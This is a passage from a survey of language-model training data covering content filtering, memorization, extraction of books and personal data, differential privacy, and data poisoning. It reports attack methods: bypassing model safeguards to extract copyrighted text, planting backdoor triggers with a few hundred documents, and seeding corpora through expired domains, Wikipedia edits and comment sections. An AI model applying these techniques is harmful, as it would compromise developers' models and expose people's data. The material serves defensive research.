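Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token filtering refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think token filtering makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. But their filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease,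 so a developer could not easily get such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

The method depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text, but the model gets somewhat worse at everything. Filtering also may not keep getting more effective as models grow far beyond 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few more in the prompt.

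Medicine is also easier to filter out than weapons knowledge in one respect, because the researchers could remove all of it. Much of the knowledge useful for making a biological weapon is also useful for making a vaccine, so someone has to decide what to remove, and a more precise filter can only apply that decision.

### Removing toxic text

Removing insults, threats and hate speech from the training data should make a pre-trained model's output less abusive, because the model imitates its training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for models without post-training in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4, the filtered web corpus described earlier, and for some of them added text from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan to the training data. When 4chan made up 10 percent of the data, the average toxicity of the output rose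 from 41 to 50 on one set of prompts and from 31 to 46 on another, on a scale from 0 to 100.

But few people use a model without post-training. Li and colleagues found that the models trained on some 4chan text were easier to make polite afterwards. They suggest this is because of how a model stores concepts.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

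E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i,

where v(i) is the concept's direction, written as a vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, while 1 means that it lies along the same line as at least one of them.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for frank discussion of illness. If a developer shifts the model ten units away from toxicity, the model also moves eight units away from frank discussion of illness. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only two. Low entanglement therefore lets a developer suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities.

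Li and colleagues first tested this in a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 artificial features. When they increased the share of training data containing the rarer features, those features became less entangled. In the billion-parameter models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were slightly but reliably more accurate on the model trained with 4chan text, which suggests that this model represented toxicity more distinctly.

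They then tried several ways of reducing toxic output. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table shows the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, and a higher error means a less capable model.

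| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 10% 4chan, fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
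| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The advantage of the 4chan data is large with DPO and weak steering but small with supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering gives the most striking toxicity score, 2.6, but it also damages the model's predictions the most. A fairer comparison is between treatments that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model has much lower toxicity on the first set of prompts and slightly higher toxicity on the second.

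Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is better evidence for keeping some toxic text than for keeping any particular amount. Steering worked best with 10 percent 4chan text, but the researchers tested only steps of five percentage points, on small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. They also kept the amount of clean text constant, so models given 4chan text trained on more text in total. 4chan is also an extreme source. A developer could try news reports about abuse or discussions of why a remark is offensive, which might teach a model to recognize toxicity with less imitation of it.

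Anyone who downloads a model's weights can turn off steering, because it is applied while the model runs. The model is then more toxic than one trained on clean text. Keeping forum abuse in the training data also keeps whatever it contains about the people it targets, including their names and addresses. A company that controls access to its model has more reason to accept these drawbacks than one that publishes the weights.

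### Why the two kinds of filtering differ

Removing biology papers from the training data makes a model safer, while removing abusive text can make it harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first involves knowledge and the second involves propensities. A model needs precise facts to explain how a virus spreads, and those facts come from a small part of the corpus. To insult someone or agree to a harmful request, it needs only a certain style of response, which it can produce with words learned from ordinary text.

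They tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. Both models were small, and the comparison involved only one filtered corpus, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. But it also fits Rathi and Radford's results, because medicine, unlike most rudeness, has a vocabulary that a filter can remove.

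For now, developers have good reason to remove detailed hazardous knowledge from training data, but much weaker reason to remove every toxic sentence. They should judge a toxicity filter by how the finished assistant behaves, because a model trained on the filtered data would always look better in a comparison made right after pre-training.

### Using only text with permission

Developers can also select data by its source and the terms on which it was obtained. The influential paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) argues for smaller, better documented corpora. It argues that even a huge web corpus underrepresents some groups, because they write far less of the web than others and filters remove some of what they do write. Without documentation, nobody can tell which views a corpus overrepresents or correct for it, and documentation becomes harder to add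 as the corpus grows. The paper therefore recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

A developer can document each collection by recording its source, date, language, license and the reason for choosing it, without reading all of it. These records alone would answer many of the questions that outsiders cannot answer about current models. Bender and her co-authors did not ask for someone to read every page, which would limit datasets much more tightly. At the reading speed used earlier, 1,000 people working for a year could read about 40 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what each *Deep Ignorance* model trained on.

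The main argument against stricter selection is that models need large amounts of data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the best results from a fixed amount of computing by training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. A small corpus may also contain almost nothing on rare subjects or in less common languages, so a strict limit could exclude some of the people whom Bender and her co-authors wanted to include.

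*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) partially tests how restricting training data to public-domain and openly licensed text affects model performance. It describes an eight-terabyte corpus of such text, which its developers believe is the largest of its kind. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. They report that these models perform comparably to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

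This is good evidence that unlicensed text has no special quality that a small model needs. It does not settle whether there is enough licensed text to train the largest models. At about six bytes per English word, eight terabytes is about 1.8 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than 32 trillion. Comma v0.1-2T almost certainly trained on some of its text more than once. By Hoffmann's rule, the corpus is large enough to train a model with about 90 billion parameters, which is enough for many uses but much smaller than the largest models.

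A corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text is also likely to contain little writing about hobbies or arguments from forums, because the people who write these rarely choose a license. Governments and scientific journals, by contrast, often publish on open terms. An open license also solves only some of the problems with scraped data. A public-domain court record can contain a home address, and anyone can attach an open license to text they copied from someone else. An author who chose an open license in 2010 may never have considered that a company would train a model on the work.

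Apertus, a publicly supported Swiss project involving the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, follows a looser rule. *Apertus* (2025) says the developers used openly available web data but excluded sites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already copied them. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and reported results close to those of the best models with fully public training data.

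Apertus had about eight times as much text as Common Pile contains, in large part because Apertus could use a page unless its owner had objected, while Common Pile needed a license. The lack of an objection is weak evidence of consent, particularly from people who have never heard of a crawler. The Apertus rule also doesn't keep the corpus small enough for people to check. Still, Apertus shows that a developer can honor objections and collect as much text as FineWeb originally contained.

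Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had adopted a policy of training only on licensed data by late 2026. Their public summaries show that both companies use material from other sources in addition to scraped data, not in place of it.

To measure how much a stricter policy would lower performance, a large company could train two models of moderate size on equal amounts of text, one from its usual corpus and one from licensed sources, and publish the scores. Computing for all the pre-training runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, so a large company could easily afford an experiment of that size.

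## What models memorize and how much can be extracted

Suppose the running club's race report passes every filter with the organizer's mobile number still in it. Whether someone can later extract the number from the model depends largely on how many copies of the page were in the training data and how large the model is. Researchers can now measure this risk fairly well for long passages, but they still disagree about short pieces of personal data.

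### Why training stores some text word for word

During pre-training, a model can usually improve its next-token predictions by learning general patterns, such as English grammar or the usual order of events in a race report. But no general pattern predicts a particular phone number. If the number is ten random digits, a model that has learned only to expect ten digits has a one in ten billion chance of producing the right ones. It can do better only if its weights encode that number.

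Training on one copy of a page changes a model's weights very slightly, and training on billions of other pages can largely undo that change. Each additional copy of the page strengthens the change again.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted memorized text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated text from the model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and found training text in 604 of them. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues studied the effect of repetition in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022). They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a dataset of web text. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often.

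*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) finds that extraction is more likely when the training data contains more copies of the text, the model is larger or the prompt is longer. A six-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the test passages word for word with a 50-token prompt and 65 percent with a 450-token prompt. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the test, so these rates are much higher than for typical training text. A longer prompt makes memorized text easier to retrieve but doesn't change what the weights contain.

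Text that appears often on the web may also be simpler, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary corpus how much each extra copy increases memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models on web text to which they had added book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times.

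More copies of a text in the training data led to more memorization, and a model with eight billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a text than one with a billion. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than one trained on 100 billion.

Timing also had a large effect. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one that had received them throughout. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that another family of models, Pythia, did much of its memorizing early in training. The two results are compatible if later copies of the same text reinforced what the Pythia models had already learned.

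### The standard test

To test for memorization, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 as a prompt, and compare its continuation with the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most probable next token, and only an exact match counts as memorization.

This version gives a yes-or-no answer, but real products usually choose at random among the more probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. A more informative test calculates the probability *p* that one continuation matches the target, which is the product of the probabilities of the 50 target tokens, each given the text before it. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 96 percent reproduces the whole target about 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

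People can also ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing a memorized passage each time it is run, the chance of getting the passage at least once in 100 tries is about 63 percent. A developer who tried the prompt once would almost certainly conclude that the passage was safe, while someone who tried it 300 times would have a 95 percent chance of getting it.

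Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that an early Llama model from Meta had a 14 percent chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. The simplest test, which always chooses the most probable token, would have missed this because the resulting text differed slightly from the book. Counting that text and one other close match, the model had at least a 36 percent chance of producing the passage exactly or nearly so.

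Requiring an exact match understates the risk, since a moved comma hardly matters to a reader. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, on Wikipedia text. They found that 1.42 percent of the passages had at least a one in 1,000 chance of being extracted exactly, and 2.57 percent did when small differences were allowed.

### Telling memorization from a good guess

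A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, because the sentence is easy to predict. Most people could complete "thank you very" without recalling a particular document. A test for memorization therefore needs a target passage long enough to make a lucky guess implausible. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of target length in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the same test on Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and on similar passages it had not. With targets of only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore have been ordinary prediction.

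Cooper and colleagues also examined an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a particular sentence. Its developers had used it to make a model output a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. With the same method, they made the model output something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model was trained, so the model could not have memorized it. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's remark, but success with this method is not evidence that it did.

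Comparing training text with new text can also reveal memorization that nobody could extract. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave the next 50 tokens a tiny probability, but one far higher than it gave comparable text it hadn't trained on. The lowest threshold for claiming memorization was a probability of 10^−27, at which someone would need about a billion billion billion attempts to get the passage once. The researchers therefore propose calling text extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorization and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce the text.

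This distinction is useful because a developer worried about leaks can ignore a passage with a probability of 10^−27. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether the weights still contain a copy of that passage in the legal sense.

### Whole books

The most striking evidence of extraction comes from novels. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue and kept asking for more. They measured the share of the book that the model reproduced in order and nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words.

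Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. The researchers extracted this text without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to overcome a model's refusals), though they had to work around output filters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The longest single passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words long, and the whole Gemini experiment cost $2.44.

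Most of the other experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. This can still be a lot of text, since 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. But the results are weak evidence about books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, and they mainly reported the most successful run for each. They also adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the percentages don't show which company's model is safest.

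To control for lucky guesses, the researchers tried the same method on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training, and it failed at the first step every time. The measure correctly excluded the large amount of new text that the models wrote using the target book's characters and plot.

These novels are probably easy to extract partly because their text is repeated across the web, not just because they are famous. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, their models memorized both about equally well, though the larger models memorized the popular books slightly better. A famous novel is more likely to appear on the web in many copies and quotations, and deduplication can miss many of the quotations because each has different text around it.

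### A disputed claim about fine-tuning

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claims that fine-tuning can make commercial models reproduce 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning data. The longest word-for-word passages exceeded 460 words, which is strong evidence that the models had memorized parts of those books before fine-tuning.

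The larger percentage is much less convincing. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that it counts matches of only five words. The researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, and counted every word in the book that was part of at least one match. With that much text, many ordinary five-word phrases will match by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which could reveal some of the wording even though the researchers removed longer overlaps.

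Cooper helped develop the stricter measure that Ahmed and colleagues used, so he is not neutral, but the objection is sound. In the study, models fine-tuned on synthetic text reproduced almost nothing, which suggests that the summaries alone don't account for the result. But a model trained on novels will also use more of the phrases novelists use. Running the same test on a newly published novel would show how much of the 85 to 90 percent comes from chance.

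### What comes out in ordinary use

Extraction tests measure what a determined person can get from a model, for example by pasting in the first 50 tokens of a training document, which most users never do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared deliberate extraction with ordinary use in three open models, including the more recent OLMo 3 32B. Because the training data were public, they could search the whole corpus for everything the models produced.

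When the prompts were everyday sentences, at most three outputs in 10,000 consisted entirely of a training passage of 50 tokens or more. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the rate was 14 to 52 in 10,000. These documents were a random sample, which is probably the main reason the rates are so much lower than for famous novels.

Surprisingly, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as they did when given the openings of real documents, and in one case more. Most of the unprompted text was software licenses, code and templates. Without a prompt, a model probably tends to start a common kind of document, and the most common documents are the ones it has memorized best. Copying this kind of text is fairly harmless, but a developer who measured only the total amount of copied text could not tell a license from a medical record.

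*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports similarly low rates for AMALIA, a model trained on Portuguese web pages. The researchers gave it the first half of a document, up to about 2,000 tokens, and more than 99 percent of its continuations matched the original for six words or fewer. But this test stops counting matching words at the first difference, so it could miss a long passage with one changed word near the beginning. Even if only one document in 10,000 were extractable, a corpus of a billion documents would contain 100,000 extractable ones.

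### Personal data

Memorization is harder to test for personal data, which are often short or predictable. A phone number may be only a few tokens long, well below the 50 that researchers normally require, and an email address can often be guessed from a person's name and employer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier studies therefore mistook many good guesses for leaks.

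Researchers tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all from the models' public training data. They gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the original document. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers.

They then measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained. In simplified form, the overlap between a prompt *p* and a target *s* is

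c(s, p) = length of the longest string they share / length of s.

If the prompt contains the fax number 5550142 and the target is the phone number 5550143, they share the first six of their seven digits, an overlap of 0.86. The phone numbers that the largest model got right had an average overlap of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for both kinds of data fell to almost zero. The models also almost never produced the right address or number when given little more than a person's name.

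This is good evidence that simple success rates exaggerate memorization, but not that models rarely memorize personal data. Excluding high-overlap prompts also excludes any cases where the model had memorized the answer and the prompt happened to contain a clue. The models were also small by current standards, and the study didn't compare data that appeared once with data that appeared many times.

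Wei and colleagues made that comparison using invented biographies with randomly chosen details, which a model could not have learned elsewhere. When a biography had appeared 16 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew the rest of it could recover a missing detail from the larger model with close to 100 percent accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also reports that extraction increases with repetition and model size, and recommends keeping repeated personal information out of training data.

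The running club organizer's number is therefore probably fairly safe if it appeared on one page, and much less safe if it was at the bottom of every race report for ten years. If someone's email address follows the usual pattern at their company, a model can guess it without having memorized it, and removing the address from the training data would not prevent that. Leakage from later training on users' chats is a separate risk, because those datasets are much smaller.

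### Was a particular record used?

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the model would never reproduce it. An artist might want to know whether a company trained on their website, or a patient whether a leaked letter ended up in the training data. Extracting a record can prove that it was used, but failing to extract it doesn't prove that it wasn't, because models memorize only a small part of their training data.

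The usual way to test whether a record was in the training data is to check whether the model predicts it unusually well. But records differ greatly in how predictable they are. A model may predict a standard cookie notice it never trained on far better than an unusual poem it did train on. Training on one copy of the poem improves the prediction only slightly, and an outsider doesn't know how well the model would have predicted the poem without that training.

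Wei and colleagues tested four such methods on their largest model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the AUC of the best method in each case at distinguishing records in the training data from records left out. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
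| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These methods do barely better than chance on a record that appeared once in the training data. They become reliable only when the record is repeated so often that extraction may also work. Luo and colleagues tested eight methods on text containing email addresses and also got nearly random results.

Some earlier studies reported much better results because of a flaw in their design. They compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's training with articles from afterwards, and a program could tell the two groups apart by the dates and events they mentioned. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also used newer articles as the untrained text in their Wikipedia comparison, so a similar difference could have affected their results. They acknowledge that the reliability of their method depends on how well the two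 groups match.

People who suspect that a company used their data can therefore rarely confirm it by testing the model. They usually need the developer to search the training corpus.

### Preventing memorization

The simplest protection is deduplication, but it leaves one copy of everything and can miss facts repeated in different words. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography, attackers could still recover personal details. When the number of copies was high, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger model if it had trained on paraphrases than if it had trained on identical copies.

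Wei and colleagues also recommend training on a larger corpus and placing sensitive data early in training. Most developers already want as much data as they can get. Ordering the data takes little effort, but developers have to know which data are sensitive, and if they know a particular page is sensitive, they can usually just remove it. Ordering makes more sense for whole categories, such as training on forum pages early and saving encyclopedias and textbooks for the end.

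Developers can also change the loss function, the formula that measures the model's prediction errors during training. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving some tokens, such as one in four, out of the calculation, much as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens in loss masking. The software decides whether to leave out a token based on the words just before it, so it leaves out the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage.

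If training leaves one token in four out of the loss function, a model reproducing a 50-token passage has to guess about 12 tokens that it never learned to predict there. If it guesses each correctly 70 percent of the time, it gets all 12 right only about 1.4 percent of the time. Hans and colleagues tested this by training a model on 100 Wikipedia articles, showing it each article 100 times. It memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss function, and none when one token in four was left out. The developers of Apertus used a version of this method and report that it strongly reduced word-for-word recall without harming performance.

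The method works less well for short text. If a phone number is four tokens long, the chance that all four remain in the calculation is (3/4)^4, so about 32 percent of such numbers would get no protection. Leaving out more tokens would help but would waste more of the training data.

### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

None of these methods guarantees that a particular record will stay private. Differential privacy does, within limits that the developer chooses. Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except for one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

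Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small amount δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the outcome, so the model could not learn anything from its data.

Differentially private training calculates separately how each record would change the model's weights. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, adds the changes together and then adds random noise before updating the model. The limit stops any one record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The model still learns patterns that appear in thousands of records.

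Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters released in September 2025. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Since e^2 is about 7.4, any current or future membership test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unused records can correctly flag at most about 7.4 percent of used ones. Google also ran the usual extraction test with 50-token prompts and detected no memorization.

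The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, not a person. The full guarantee would apply to the organizer's phone number if it appeared in one sequence, but if it appeared in ten, the guarantee for all ten together would have an ε of 20. That gives no useful protection, because e^20 is about 485 million. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to deduplicate their data, and even then a well-known person may appear in thousands of different sequences.

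The noise also makes the model much worse. VaultGemma answered 26.5 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25 percent. Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 38.4 percent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent and Gemma 3 1B 39.8 percent. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because noise that prevents a model from learning a phone number from one page also prevents it from learning an obscure fact that way. Google describes VaultGemma as about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. That might be acceptable for a model that sorts medical records, but it is too large a loss for a general assistant.

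## How outsiders can plant text in training data

Anyone who can post on a website may be able to get text into a training corpus. For example, a shoe company could praise its own shoes in the comments on a running club's race report and on thousands of similar pages, hoping that a future model will recommend the shoes. This is called data poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers to do it.

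A company might want a model to favor its brand, and a government or fraudster might want it to repeat a false claim. Either change would affect everyone who asks about the subject. Other attackers may want to degrade a model's output, in general or on one topic. A backdoor is harder to notice than these changes because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger, and testers usually don't know what it is.

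An attack works only if every step in a sequence succeeds. A website must publish the text, and a crawler must copy the page before anyone removes it. The curation pipeline must keep the page, including the planted part. The model must learn from the text during pre-training, and the effect must last through post-training. Most experiments test only some of these steps, so an alarming result about one step may be weak evidence that a real attack would succeed.

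### Getting text into a dataset

Researchers have known for years that altered training data can change a model, but most of their experiments assumed that an attacker could alter the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets that, like LAION-5B, consist of links. When a linked site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar dataset, COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset.

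Even a much smaller share can be enough. The researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified the targeted image 60 percent of the time.

Attackers can also plant text through Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism not yet reverted. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

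The reach of an attack through Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for an early OLMo model, so an attacker could have altered up to 0.27 percent of that corpus. But according to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in the more recent Dolma 3. The same attack would reach about 0.004 percent of those documents. To plant more text, an attacker would have to use the rest of the web.

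### Why a fixed number of documents matters

Until recently, researchers usually measured an attack by the percentage of the corpus the attacker controlled. That made large models look fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of trillions of tokens is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to output gibberish after a particular phrase.

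The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the average probability that a model gives each token. A perplexity of 100 means a typical token had about a 1 percent chance. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output noticeably worse. With 250 planted documents, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work.

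The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model, but only 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need for each model if the requirement were always 0.0035 percent of the tokens, and how many if the number stayed at 250.

| Training corpus | Fixed percentage (0.0035%) | Fixed number |
|---|---|---|
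| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 5,400 | 250 |
| 32 trillion tokens (the size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus) | 667,000 | 250, if the pattern holds |

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the corpus, a larger corpus gives developers no protection. It also draws on more websites where an attacker could post.

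This result is a little surprising, because Wei and colleagues found that a model memorizes a repeated text less well when it trains on a larger corpus. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the larger corpus. But Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered most. A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns about it.

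The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 other examples. Attackers who can get examples into post-training, for instance through users' conversations or ratings, may therefore not need many.

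The main experiment has limits. Its backdoor made models output gibberish after a strange phrase, which is fairly harmless. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass a model's safeguards or insert faults into code. The largest corpus in the experiment was less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V4's. The researchers did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would last through realistic post-training, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also placed the documents directly in the corpus. Anthropic argues that getting text into the corpus is the attacker's main difficulty, so needing fewer documents helps the attacker less than it seems to.

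The fixed number also applies to a narrow behavior that the model otherwise never learns. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training data and measured how much worse each model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, was approximately

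Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it trained. If a were 1, for example, a tenth of the corrupted text would do a tenth of the damage. For this aim the percentage does matter, and 250 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would have almost no effect on general quality.

### How many comments could reach a corpus

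Graf and colleagues followed planted text through much more of the chain. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4 percent. In the simulation described earlier, the extraction program kept 71.9 percent of the comments they planted, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed Dolma 3's filters. The chance that a crawled page could carry planted text into the corpus is therefore

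0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. Out of a billion crawled pages, about 34 million would have comments, 24 million would still have them after extraction, and 1.3 million would pass the filters.

This estimate is roughly what an attacker could achieve by posting on every page with comments, which no real attacker could do. In a larger sample of pages with comments, only 84,429 of 372,883, or 23 percent, accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 percent. The researchers did not post on real websites, which would have been unethical, so they could not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove.

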